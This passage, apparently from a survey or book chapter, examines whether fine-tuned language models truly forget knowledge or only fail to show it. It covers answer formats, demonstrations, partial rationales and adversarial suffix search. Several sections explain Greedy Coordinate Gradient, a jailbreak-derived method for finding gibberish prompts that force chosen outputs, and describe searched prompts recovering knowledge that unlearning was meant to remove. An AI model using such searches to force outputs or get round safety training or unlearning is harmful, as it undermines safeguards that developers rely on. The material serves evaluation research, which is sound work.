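The last of these checks is to ask the same questions again while giving the model less freedom in how it answers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used it to test the 3.0-point commonsense loss that all twelve fine-tuned versions had shown. When they asked the same 300 questions with a prompt that allowed only a letter as the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points, and they withdrew the claim that the models had forgotten commonsense.

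They were right to withdraw it. If training had erased the models' commonsense knowledge, a shorter answer format should not have brought it back. The 1.7-point gain means little, since it amounts to only about five of the 300 questions.

Their description of the loss as an artifact of the answer format is less convincing, because the letter-only prompt both simplified the answer and stopped the model from reasoning at length before answering. Perhaps the fine-tuned models know as much as before but now reason their way to worse answers. The 4.0-point commonsense gap among the Qwen model's parsed answers would fit that explanation, since those answers came in the right format after full reasoning. A tester could separate the two effects by letting the model reason freely and then asking for the letter in a second step.

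With the letter-only prompt, the original model scored 29.6% on logic, below the 33% expected from guessing, presumably because it has to work through a logic problem before answering. A constrained format is only useful for a comparison if the original model still does well with it. Otherwise both models may score the same because the format hides what each can do.

Log-likelihood scoring constrains the answer most tightly because the model writes nothing. The program calculates the probability that the model gives to each option and counts the most probable one as its answer. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used this method for a separate set of nine Greek and five English tests of general ability. The Qwen model's averages barely changed after fine-tuning, but those of the first version of GPT-OSS fell from 61.2 to 53.9 in Greek and from 75.7 to 68.0 in English. They then trained with the same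 data plus a 2% share of short examples that ended with a proper answer line, and the averages rose to 58.0 in Greek and 76.7 in English.

They attribute the original losses to the way the model ended its answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because log-likelihood scoring doesn't need a closing line. The fine-tuning must also have changed the relative probabilities of the options. The English result does make it unlikely that the Greek data unavoidably erased knowledge, since a few examples about format would hardly have taught the model half a dozen school and university subjects. A loss of 3.2 points remains for Greek, and it could be due to anything from missing knowledge to random variation between training runs.

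### When the new task's format takes over

*Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) describes a more extreme version of this problem. The researchers fine-tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter Google model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, answering only "True" or "False". During training, they also tested the model on trivia questions, with one solved example in each prompt. After 300 training steps, 90% of its trivia answers were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it gave one of those two answers over 99% of the time when asked to translate English into German.

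Wang and colleagues call this format specialization. To find out when it happens, they randomly shuffled the labels in a copy of the training data, so that the model could learn the format from it but not the task. At the start of training, the shuffled data pushed the weights in almost exactly the same direction as the real data did. After 400 steps, the two directions had little in common. The model was learning the answer format before it learned the task, which may be why performance on other tasks can collapse so early in fine-tuning.

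They also tried to keep the format out of the model's weights. They first trained a soft prompt, a sequence of trained vectors placed before the input in place of words, and left the model unchanged. Then they fine-tuned the model with the soft prompt attached, and removed the prompt when they tested other tasks. In one example, the models had to summarize a report of Lewis Hamilton's victory in the Italian Grand Prix. The original model wrote that he had won the British Grand Prix, the normally fine-tuned model wrote "True", and the model trained in two stages correctly wrote that he had won the Italian Grand Prix.

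This shows that a model can learn to judge pairs of sentences without losing its ability to summarize. But the two-stage model has different weights from the model that wrote "True", so we can't conclude that the latter could still summarize. To find out, the experimenters would have to test the damaged model itself, for instance by blocking the words "True" and "False" and seeing what it writes instead.

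### What a model can do, will do and how it complies

If format, habits and ability can all change at once, it makes sense to measure them separately. CapTrack, the framework by Thede and colleagues, does this with 28 existing benchmarks. Its ability tests cover areas such as knowledge, reasoning and robustness to other languages. Its tests of default behavior include how much a model writes and whether it attempts an underspecified request. Its tests of carrying out instructions include whether a program can parse the output.

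Researchers trained seven Qwen, Gemma and Llama models on legal or medical data and expressed each score as a percentage change from the original model's score. They used instruction fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses, and direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns to prefer the better of two responses. In a comparison with matched data and settings, DPO reduced the scores by about 2.5% on average and instruction fine-tuning reduced them by as much as 12.7%.

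The largest losses were often in default behavior. After instruction fine-tuning on the legal data, the Gemma models' score for attempting underspecified tasks fell by 54.9%, and their responses became 39.3% less verbose. Their knowledge score fell by 11.3%. The Llama models' scores fell by 4.3% for knowledge, 13.5% for instruction following and 9.2% for producing output that a program could parse. When DPO followed the fine-tuning, the loss in instruction following shrank to 1.7%.

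The division into ability, habits and compliance is useful, but the benchmarks can't fully separate the three. The tests of ability are supposed to reflect ideal prompting, yet Thede and colleagues used one fixed configuration for every model and deliberately avoided tuning it to any of them. This is sensible for detecting change, because only the model differs between two tests, but it is a weakness for measuring competence. After fine-tuning, the Llama models gave much shorter answers, with 13.6% fewer reasoning steps, and their reasoning score fell by 8.2%. Some of this drop may come from a new habit of brevity, which is a change in default behavior.

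A fixed prompt can measure competence under ideal prompting only if it is ideal for both the old model and the new one. A better approximation would be to try several prompts on a practice set, choose the best one for each model, and then compare the models on fresh questions. CapTrack already provides some of the material for this, since it includes reworded versions of two of its benchmarks.

### A score at the level of guessing

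These checks are well suited to the claim in *Selective Latent Thinking* that a small Llama model's general knowledge "is gone". The model was trained with CoLaR, a method that compresses written reasoning into internal vectors. It then scored at the level of guessing on MMLU but stayed above it on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. Guessing scores 25% on each test, and the last column of the table shows how much of the original model's lead over that score remained.

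| Test | Original | After CoLaR training | Lead that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.07 | 25.44 | 2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 37.63 | 32.34 | 58% |
| HellaSwag | 61.64 | 50.80 | 70% |

A model with no general knowledge should not keep more than half of its lead on ARC's science questions. HellaSwag is weaker evidence, because a model can do well on it by predicting how sentences continue. The ARC result is enough to reject the claim as worded, although the model may still have lost much of the more specialized knowledge that MMLU tests.

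The paper's own explanation also makes erasure seem less likely. It suggests that CoLaR's training rewrites the mapping from the model's internal states to its vocabulary. If so, the knowledge could be intact in those states while the model has trouble turning it into the right word or letter.

The usual scoring of these tests could produce the same pattern. For MMLU, evaluation programs often compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, while for HellaSwag they compare the probabilities of the full answer texts. If the experimenters did this, a model that had stopped connecting letters with options would fail MMLU but still do fairly well on HellaSwag.

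The first check is to count how often the model chose each letter. If it chose A almost every time, it would score about 25% regardless of its knowledge. An even spread would not show that the score reflects the model's knowledge, since the model could be choosing letters at random.

The deciding check is to score both the original and the trained model on the same MMLU questions by the full text of the options rather than by their letters. If the trained model rises well above 25%, much of its knowledge is still there and the claim is wrong. If it stays at 25% while the original model does well, the letters are not the problem, and it becomes much more likely that the trained model has lost the knowledge MMLU tests.

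## Asking again with other questions and with demonstrations

If the model's score is still lower after the checks on format and scoring, the next step is to find another way to ask the questions it now gets wrong. Most new versions of a question give the model some help, and the more help it gets, the weaker a correct answer is as evidence that it hadn't forgotten. Demonstrations need particular care because they can teach a model a task it no longer knows, or lower the score of a model that still knows it.

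### What each form gives away

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* uses the example fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The table shows six ways to ask a model about this fact. Most of the wording is invented.

| Form | Example | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Which well-known group made its debut at the Boardwalk? | Nothing |
| Reverse question | Where did Oasis play their first gig? | The band's name, while asking for the club |
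| Completion | A passage about the club that breaks off just before the band's name | The setting and related facts |
| Multiple choice | The original question, with Oasis, Blur, Pulp and Suede as options | The answer, among three wrong ones |
| Ranking | The original question, after which a program compares the probabilities of several names | The answer, which the model doesn't have to write |
| Few-shot | Four other trivia questions with short answers, then the original question | The kind of answer wanted |

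A paraphrase that brings the answer back is strong evidence that the model hasn't forgotten it, because the paraphrase adds no new information. But rewording often has little effect. The same study compared questions that closely followed the source text with more natural ones, and 104 statistical tests on 13 models showed no significant difference. A fine-tuned model may depend more on one wording. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on short factual questions and then reworded the test questions to three different degrees, and accuracy fell each time. It is therefore worth trying several paraphrases on both the old and the new model.

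The reverse question is a poor substitute for the original because a model can fail it without having forgotten the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the same direction as the source text, and 74% when asked in the reverse direction.

Completion gives the model the strongest cue that still leaves the answer out. The study uses Wikipedia passages that stop just before the answer, so they resemble the text from which the model probably learned the fact. The researchers chose facts that a reader couldn't guess from the passage, because a completion test can otherwise reward good guessing. For example, a passage about Manchester clubs in the early 1990s might lead a model to guess Oasis even if it had never learned who played at the Boardwalk.

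### Trivia questions after medical training

Chen and colleagues used several of these forms to examine one drop in performance. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions. Each training response gave the correct option and an explanation. They then ran general tests, some multiple-choice and others requiring a written answer.

| Test | Form of answer | Before | After |
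|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | Multiple choice | 58.14 | 59.43 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | Multiple choice | 71.54 | 72.20 |
| MMLU, other subjects | Multiple choice | 64.82 | 65.51 |
| TruthfulQA | Multiple choice | 44.17 | 42.65 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | Written | 65.03 | 43.95 |
| TriviaQA, word overlap | Written | 71.04 | 56.59 |
| PopQA, exact match | Written | 19.30 | 11.60 |

The written scores fell sharply, while the multiple-choice scores hardly moved. But these tests ask about different facts, so the model might have forgotten trivia but not school subjects. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues asked about the same facts in both forms, using a subset of TriviaQA. Exact match fell from 63.1 to 43.8, while multiple-choice accuracy changed only marginally. The model also ranked the first token of the correct answer highest almost as often as before.

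The ranking result suggests that many of these facts weren't hard to recall. If the correct first token is still the most probable one, the model will usually begin its answer correctly, and the error must come later. In one of the paper's examples, the fine-tuned model starts with the right token and then continues into an explanation, as its medical training taught it to. "Knowing but not saying" is an odd description of that failure, since the model gave the answer but didn't stop there.

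The researchers next examined 300 questions that the original model had answered correctly and the fine-tuned model had not. In 232 of them (77.3%), the problem was format or verbosity. The fine-tuned model's answers to the other 68 were wrong names, refusals, and valid answers that exact-match scoring had rejected. A second language model, acting as judge, agreed with 97.3% of these labels. When the researchers asked all 300 questions again with a 4-shot prompt, the fine-tuned model answered 90.0% correctly.

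That makes 270 recovered answers. Even if the prompt fixed every format failure, it must also have fixed at least 38 of the other 68 failures. The four solved trivia questions in the prompt are very unlikely to contain the answers to hundreds of others, so erasure is the wrong explanation for most of this sample. The remaining 30 answers may be gone, or they may need a different prompt.

The 300 questions are all ones the fine-tuned model had failed, so they are a biased sample, and demonstrations might also help the original model. The result therefore doesn't mean that the fine-tuned model is 90% as good as it was. The relevant measure is the residual gap, the difference that remains when both models get the same improved prompt on the whole test. Lenient rescoring of the saved responses would have taken less work and should have found many of the 232. The word-overlap score can't replace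 lenient rescoring because it also penalizes length. A correct one-word answer inside a twenty-word response gets about 10% of the credit.

Multiple-choice scores don't always stay stable either. When Chen and colleagues gave the same medical training to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, its score on TruthfulQA fell from 64.75 to 49.03, even though that test is multiple-choice. On TriviaQA, the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 30.57 to 1.04 by exact match, but only from 39.10 to 13.58 by word overlap. Its responses evidently still contained some correct wording, so the exact-match score alone makes the loss look more complete than it was.

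They also tried to prevent the loss by training the model to keep its original next-token probabilities on Wikipedia-style text while it learned medicine. With this training, Llama's exact-match score on TriviaQA was 51.62, so the method prevented a little over a third of the loss.

### Recognizing an answer and producing it

A model may pick Oasis from four bands without having learned about the gig at the Boardwalk. It could have guessed, or it could have combined the facts that the Boardwalk was in Manchester and that Oasis were the only Manchester band on the list. Replacing Blur, Pulp and Suede with other Manchester bands would make the question a much better test.

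The choice of wrong options matters just as much for ranking. *Inside-Out* defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one gets the higher score. One question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, Volvo and Volvo Buses, and four wrong ones, so there were eight pairs. When the researchers scored each answer by the probability that a Gemma model would write it, the correct answer scored higher in only three pairs. When they asked the model whether each answer was true and used the probability of "True", the correct answer scored higher in five. They also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states, and its scores were higher for the correct answer in all eight. If the only candidates had been Volvo and "BMW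 engines", all the methods would have given a similar ranking.

The classifier's scores showed 40% more knowledge on average than the best method based on the models' outputs, across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 7.2% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Repeated failure on the same prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model's knowledge has been erased.

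But the classifier needed labeled training questions and access to the model's internal states, and a user has neither. Its success is evidence that the information is in the weights, though it doesn't show that any prompt can elicit the answer. Using the classifier to choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the candidates by hand, accuracy rose to 32.0%, so the main obstacle was getting the model to write those answers at all.

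*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* bases its main measure on models' generated answers rather than internal states or multiple choice. The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts and sampled eight responses to each question. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually gets it right in at least one of two prompts that include the source passage, and as known only if the model usually gets all four ordinary questions right, two in each direction. By these standards, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encode 95% to 98% of the facts but fail to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first.

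Some of this gap comes from the definitions. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the six questions, independently of the others. It would "encode" 99% of the facts, because that requires only one success in two, and "know" 66%, because that requires four out of four. These figures are close to the published ones. Questions about the same fact are surely connected, so the definitions' real effect must be smaller, but the headline gap still overestimates lost access.

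The comparisons within the study are more convincing. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least popular, a small difference, but it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Reasoning before answering brought back 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% for facts it had not encoded, which serve as a control for guessing.

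If the original model could name the band and the fine-tuned model can only pick it from a list, the fine-tuned model has kept some of the knowledge and lost either the rest or the ability to retrieve it. Showing that a prompt has restored the old performance requires getting the fine-tuned model to name the band again.

### When demonstrations restore an answer

Few-shot prompts, which include solved examples, test whether a model can produce an answer, and for factual questions the examples reveal little about that answer. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on facts it could already produce and another on facts it couldn't. On new questions of the same kind, the first copy scored 40.30 and the second 28.25. With solved examples in the prompt, they scored 43.45 and 41.55. The gap shrank from about 12 points to about 2, so the second copy had presumably kept most of the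 knowledge it seemed to lack.

*Forgotten or Not Elicited* tested three sets of demonstrations and reports the result from the set that worked best for the weaker copy, which makes the gap look smaller than it would with a typical prompt. The effect of demonstrations also depends on the test. On MMLU, they helped the stronger copy more, and the gap grew from about 3 points to 13.

Gong and colleagues warn that few-shot tests can hide the effects of training data. This is a problem for a developer choosing between two data sets for a product whose users won't supply examples. It is also the reason to use few-shot prompts in a recovery test, because a difference that disappears with a better prompt is unlikely to be a difference in stored facts.

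### When demonstrations make the score worse

A failed few-shot test is harder to interpret, because further training can damage in-context learning itself. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on one classification task after another, then measured performance on four general tests, with no demonstrations and with five.

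| Model | Zero-shot before | Change | Five-shot before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-chat | 42.22 | −4.48 | 46.55 | −19.60 |
| Llama3-8b-chat | 50.67 | −5.20 | 56.32 | −8.60 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 40.86 | −0.75 | 54.01 | −5.87 |
| Llama2-13b-chat | 41.15 | +2.38 | 52.94 | −4.90 |

The five-shot score fell further than the zero-shot score in every model, and the same happened after training on text-generation tasks or on a mixture. Five demonstrations raised Llama2-7b-chat's score by about 4 points before the training and lowered it by about 11 points afterward. On HellaSwag, its five-shot accuracy fell from 58.95 to 24.21, about the level of guessing. The same model still scored 47.37 without demonstrations, but a tester who saw only the five-shot scores would probably have concluded that the ability was gone.

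The other three models still did better with demonstrations than without, so training reduced the benefit for them but didn't reverse it. Jiang and colleagues attribute the forgetting to models activating the wrong internal functions rather than to training overwriting the right ones.

Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, show mathematically how a model can gain one ability at the expense of the other. They study a single simplified layer of attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate one part of a text to another. The layer has to predict a number y from d input numbers x, where

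y = θᵀx + noise

and the hidden vector θ defines the task. Without examples, the pretrained layer has no information about θ, so it predicts zero. Its expected squared error is σ² + θᵀΣθ, where σ² is the unavoidable noise and Σ describes how the inputs vary. Given unlimited examples, it can work out θ, and the error falls to σ².

If a developer fine-tunes all the layer's weights to do one task, θ₀, without examples, the zero-shot error on θ₀ falls to σ², the best possible value. But when the prompt contains unlimited solved examples of θ₀, the error rises to σ² + θ₀ᵀΣθ₀, which is as bad as always predicting zero. If the developer instead fine-tunes only the value matrix, which determines what information the layer passes on, the extra few-shot error is 1/(d + 4)² as large, or 1% with six inputs.

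Experiments with large language models, which are far more complicated, give similar results. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* that fine-tuned Llama-2 models often did worse with demonstrations than without, even on the task they had just learned. *New News* (2025) describes models that improved at answering questions about news from their training data but sometimes got worse when the prompt contained the news itself.

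A tester can check for this damage by giving both models several examples of a rule that neither could have learned before, such as sorting words into two invented categories. If the old model can learn the rule but the new one can't, the new model's few-shot failure on the old task is weak evidence that it has forgotten that task.

Demonstrations can also hurt models whose in-context learning is intact. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested five models that reason at length before answering. For each test problem, they found the most similar problems in a collection of 114,000 and added them to the prompt with high-quality solutions. One example lowered accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On difficult science questions, one example lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points, and three lowered it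 by 4 to 8.

The models sometimes copied steps from an example that didn't apply to the test problem. In one case, both problems used the digits 1 to 8, but the example was about finding two numbers with the smallest difference, and the test problem was about divisibility by 22. The model used the example's method of splitting the digits into two groups with similar sums, and got the test problem wrong. Removing the example after the model finished reasoning but before it wrote its answer recovered part of the loss.

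Results from 2026 are mixed. In *Absurd World* (2026), a test of reasoning about altered versions of everyday situations, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.00 in the basic version and between 0.88 and 0.98 with demonstrations. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) leaves demonstrations out on hard problems because they can limit how long the model reasons. But in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), demonstrations greatly helped three recent commercial models track positions in a graph without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% with 32 demonstrations. Demonstrations may therefore be more useful when models cannot write out their reasoning.

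A long prompt can also make a model fail to follow an instruction, without any further training. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave models writing tasks with a formatting rule, such as using only capital letters, and then added other work. DeepSeek-V3.1 followed the rule 89.3% of the time without the added work and 72.2% of the time when the prompt also contained five arithmetic problems. With a prominent heading above the rule and a reminder at the end, it followed the rule every time. That prompt also dropped the original writing task, so the heading and reminder may not explain all of the improvement. Repeating the instruction after a long series of demonstrations is still sensible.

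### When demonstrations teach the task

The opposite risk is that the demonstrations supply what the model has lost. Suppose the model that answered "Health and Wellness" to the question about Maria gives a topic label to every pair of sentences and scores zero. A few demonstrations show it the three permitted answers. If it now picks one of them at random, it will score about 33% without comparing any sentences, so only the gain above 33% should be counted as recovery.

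*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes two ways a model can use examples. In task recognition, the examples only indicate which familiar task to do, and the model relies on what it learned in training. In task learning, the model works out a new rule from the examples themselves. Examples that restore performance through task recognition are eliciting an ability the model still has, but task learning could restore performance even if the ability had been completely erased.

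Early results suggested that demonstrations help mainly through recognition. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that models could keep up to 95% of the benefit when the prompt contained only the example inputs or only the set of labels, provided the format was right. This is less reassuring for current models, because the 2023 study found that task learning improves considerably with larger models and more examples, while recognition improves little.

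Changing the labels helps separate recognition from learning. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024) measures recognition by giving the examples random labels from the permitted set, so they show the task but not the correct rule. It measures learning by replacing the labels with unrelated symbols, so the model has to work out the rule from the examples. If the model judges Maria's sentences well after examples with random labels, it must have had the skill already. A bad result is harder to interpret, because a model that learns readily from examples may have learned the wrong rule from the random labels.

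For facts, and for tests whose answers need a particular layout, a tester can use examples that contain only the format, as Harmon and colleagues suggest. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tried something close to this on school mathematics problems. They replaced the questions and solutions in the examples with "xxx" and kept only the closing phrase "So the answer is". These nearly empty examples still raised the score, but the benefit vanished when the researchers removed the phrase too. The scoring program had taken the last number in the response as the answer, and the examples had led the models to put their answer there. After the researchers corrected the program, recent models did about as well or better with no examples.

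Some older and weaker models, including Llama-2 7B, gained from complete worked examples even under the corrected scoring. If such a model recovers its performance in mathematics with few-shot prompting, the examples could have supplied reasoning the model lacked.

Format-only examples for TriviaQA are easy to write. The question "What color is the green bicycle?" with the answer "Green" shows that the answer should be short, without including any trivia. If examples like this recovered as many of the 300 medical-training failures as Chen and colleagues recovered with their 4-shot prompt, the format would explain nearly all of them. If real trivia questions recovered many more, the model would apparently also need a cue about the kind of knowledge to use. Examples for the entailment task necessarily reveal the labels, so the fairest comparison is to name the three labels in the instruction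 for both models and then measure how much the solved examples add.

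## Giving part of the reasoning, or a searched suffix

Demonstrations help a model by showing it answers to other questions. A tester can also help with the failed question itself, by supplying the start of a correct rationale or by searching for extra text that changes the answer. Both methods can bring back nearly all of a model's lost answers. But the tester uses the correct answer to prepare the help, so the help may give the answer away.

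Sun and colleagues tried both methods in their 2024 study of pseudo forgetting, the most complete early test of the idea. They fine-tuned five models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, on 15 classification tasks in sequence. Each task had 1,000 training examples, with a rationale for every answer. By the end, accuracy on the earlier tasks had fallen an average of 53 points from its peak in Qwen2-0.5B and 14 points in Llama2-13B.

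### Supplying the start of a rationale

In the first experiment, the model received the original instruction and had to continue a reply that began with the first fraction k of a correct rationale. If the rationale had 100 words and k was 0.1, the model got the first ten. The main tests were MNLI and RTE, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, choosing from three labels in MNLI and two in RTE.

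Accuracy rose with k in every model. Llama2-13B returned to its earlier accuracy at k = 0.3 on RTE and k = 0.4 on MNLI, and the smaller models needed more of the rationale.

Sun and colleagues also checked how often these openings revealed the answer. For 100 rationales from each task, they showed GPT-4o the opening and the correct label, but not the two sentences, and asked whether the opening led to that label without any further reasoning. The table shows the share of openings that GPT-4o judged to do so, at the value of k each model needed to recover on both tasks.

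| Model | k needed | MNLI openings that give the answer away | RTE openings that give the answer away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 0.4 | 27% | 22% |
| Llama2-7B | 0.5 | 51% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 76% | 64% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.8 | not tested | not tested |

The rate stayed around 5% only up to k = 0.2, the range Sun and colleagues treat as clean. No model recovered fully within that range. The researchers concede that the models may have been using the partial solutions they received rather than an ability they had kept.

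The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models did recover partly at k = 0.2. But even an opening that doesn't contain the answer can help a model that has lost the skill. One MNLI rationale starts by explaining that we must establish the logical relationship between the two sentences. For a model that has been sorting forum questions, this is effectively an instruction to compare sentences. As with demonstrations, only the gain above the accuracy expected from guessing (a third on MNLI, half on RTE) counts as evidence of retained skill.

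The leak check also misses weaker clues. It used GPT-4o to judge whether an opening settled the answer, so an opening that only ruled out "contradiction" would pass, although it would raise a guesser's score on MNLI from 33% to 50%. Such clues are quite likely here because Sun and colleagues gave Llama3.1-70B the correct answer before it wrote each rationale, and a writer who already knows the conclusion tends to mention the relevant details first.

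A tester could check whether the model is merely following the hint by having the same writer justify a wrong label and giving the model the start of that rationale. The model should usually answer wrong if it is merely following the hint, but often answer correctly if it can still compare sentences.

Part of a solution can help a model solve math problems that it seems unable to solve. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, collected problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all of 128 attempts. Given a short opening from a human-written solution, the model could solve some of them. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, reports that success on hard problems rises almost steadily with the share of the solution supplied, from nearly none to nearly all. We should therefore expect the rising curves in Sun and colleagues' experiment whether or not a model ever had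 the ability.

These studies are an imperfect substitute for testing a model that never learned the task. A model can fail 128 times and still have the relevant knowledge, and the Qwen model had already learned plenty of mathematics. But the studies show that a model can finish a solution it apparently could not start.

### Searching for a suffix

The second experiment tried to avoid this problem by supplying no reasoning at all. Sun and colleagues kept the original instruction and added a suffix, a string of apparently meaningless tokens. They looked for a suffix S that would make a chosen target text T more probable after the instruction I, which means minimizing the loss:

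L(S) = −log p(T | I, S)

The search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, comes from research on getting chatbots to break their safety rules. It starts with a filler suffix, often a row of exclamation marks. For each position, it uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss most. It then runs the model on a selection of these replacements, keeps the one that gives the lowest loss, and repeats the process. The model's weights don't change.

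For each task, Sun and colleagues took 100 items that the model had answered correctly before the later training and incorrectly afterward. They searched for a separate suffix for every item and tried three kinds of target:

- the correct answer, in the form "The answer is:" followed by the label and the beginning of an explanation
- the first 20% of the rationale that Llama3.1-70B had written
- the first 20% of the rationale that the model itself had written before it forgot the task

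They measured success by the recovery rate, the share of the N items that the forgetting model M now answered correctly:

recovery rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[M(Iᵢ, Sᵢ) = Aᵢ]

Here Aᵢ is the correct answer to item i, and the bracket equals 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise. The rates were above 90% across models and tasks. Mistral-7B recovered all the MNLI items and 95.44% of the items in QQP, which asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The model that had replied "Health and Wellness" to an entailment question answered "entailment" when given a suffix. Sun and colleagues took these results as direct evidence that the models had not forgotten the tasks.

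That conclusion holds only if the suffixes contain no information about the answers. The search selected them for making an answer, or part of a rationale for it, more probable, so they may carry such information even though they look meaningless. The first kind of target contains the answer. The other two are less direct, but the GPT-4o check covered only the rationales written by Llama3.1-70B, not the models' own. In the one published example of a model's own rationale, the opening contains the claim that the first sentence "implies the presence and involvement of a doctor", which already sounds like an argument for entailment.

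Even the suffixes can be meaningful. One, for a task with yes-or-no questions, contains "doesn", "mentioned" and "However" among exclamation marks. These words could easily push a model toward answering no. Others contain words such as "Fifth" and "April", which are hard to read as hints.

The exclamation marks are some evidence for Sun and colleagues' interpretation. They are probably left over from the filler, which would mean that the search changed only a few tokens and that the model needed only a small change to its prompt. But a few tokens may be enough to supply the answer. Choosing among three labels requires about 1.6 bits of information, and a single token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 15.

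Testing only failed items also favors recovery, as it did with the 300 trivia questions. Random guesses would "recover" a third of the failed MNLI items, and a search makes a very large number of attempts at each item.

### How far a searched prompt can force an answer

If a search can make a model produce almost any chosen output, a high recovery rate is weak evidence of what the model knows. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) studied this in *What's the Magic Word?* using control theory, the mathematics of steering a system toward a desired state. They define the reachable set of a text as all the outputs that some added prompt can make the model produce after that text.

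For a single attention layer, they proved a limit on this set. No prompt of n tokens can bring about a desired output if

d > n × γ

where d is the size of the part of the layer's existing output that points away from the desired one, and γ depends on the layer's weights and inputs. The right-hand side grows with n, so longer prompts leave fewer outputs out of reach. *When control meets large language models* (2026) draws the same conclusion.

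They then took passages from Wikipedia and, for three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that would make the model produce a chosen token next. They succeeded over 97% of the time for the token that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time for the model's 75 most likely tokens. When they drew target tokens evenly from the model's whole ranking, they still succeeded 46% of the time with Falcon-7b. Sometimes adding four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

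This makes the recovery rates much less impressive. For the same pair of sentences, a search would probably succeed often whether it aimed at "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". But Bhargava and colleagues tested only a single next token, whereas Sun and colleagues' models wrote whole replies.

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used the same kind of search to make models write complete sentences. One gibberish prompt made a Llama-2 model write "Pet of the Day: September 27, 2017". With prompts of 20 tokens, the search succeeded for 91% of targets of up to ten tokens on Vicuna-7B and 71% on Llama-2-7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20% on Vicuna-7B and below 10% on Llama-2-7B. For strings of random tokens, they were below 3%.

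Sun and colleagues' answer target begins with a short statement of the label, and such a search can often force the model to produce text like that. Their rationale targets are longer. One published example has about 35 words, so a search would rarely get the model to reproduce it exactly. An exact match isn't necessary, because the recovery rate counts only the final label.

The suffixes also have little practical use. Cherepanova and Zou found that removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of their successful prompts. If every question needed its own suffix, a user would have to know the answer, or a rationale for it, before searching.

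Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, suggest a stricter test of whether a model has stored a text. They search for the shortest prompt that makes the model produce the text exactly, then calculate:

compression ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt

They count the text as memorized only if the ratio is above 1, meaning the text is longer than the prompt that elicits it. Searches found prompts that elicited random strings and news sentences published after the models' training, but these prompts were never shorter than the text. By contrast, a 1.4-billion-parameter model passed the test for almost half of a set of famous quotations.

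A label such as "entailment" fails this test if the suffix is longer than the label. A rationale might pass, but that would mean little, because much of its wording comes from the two sentences in the prompt. The test suits memorized texts better than skills such as comparing sentences, but testers can still usefully compare the length of the help with the length of what the model had to contribute.

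Schwarzschild and colleagues also took a Llama-2 model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books, and searched for prompts that would make it begin with an affirmative reply. These prompts elicited 50% of the correct answers, compared with 57% from the original model. The search used no information about the correct answers, so this is much better evidence that the knowledge survived. Sun and colleagues could have done something similar by aiming every search at the same general opening about comparing two sentences.

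Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, go further and argue that a searched prompt can add knowledge even when the search uses only a handful of questions. They examined other researchers' experiment on unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model. Those researchers had fitted one 100-token string on fewer than ten questions, and with it the unlearned model scored nearly 55% on a four-option biology test of fewer than 1,300 questions. Feng and colleagues estimate that 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits of information, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 bits in the test's correct answers.

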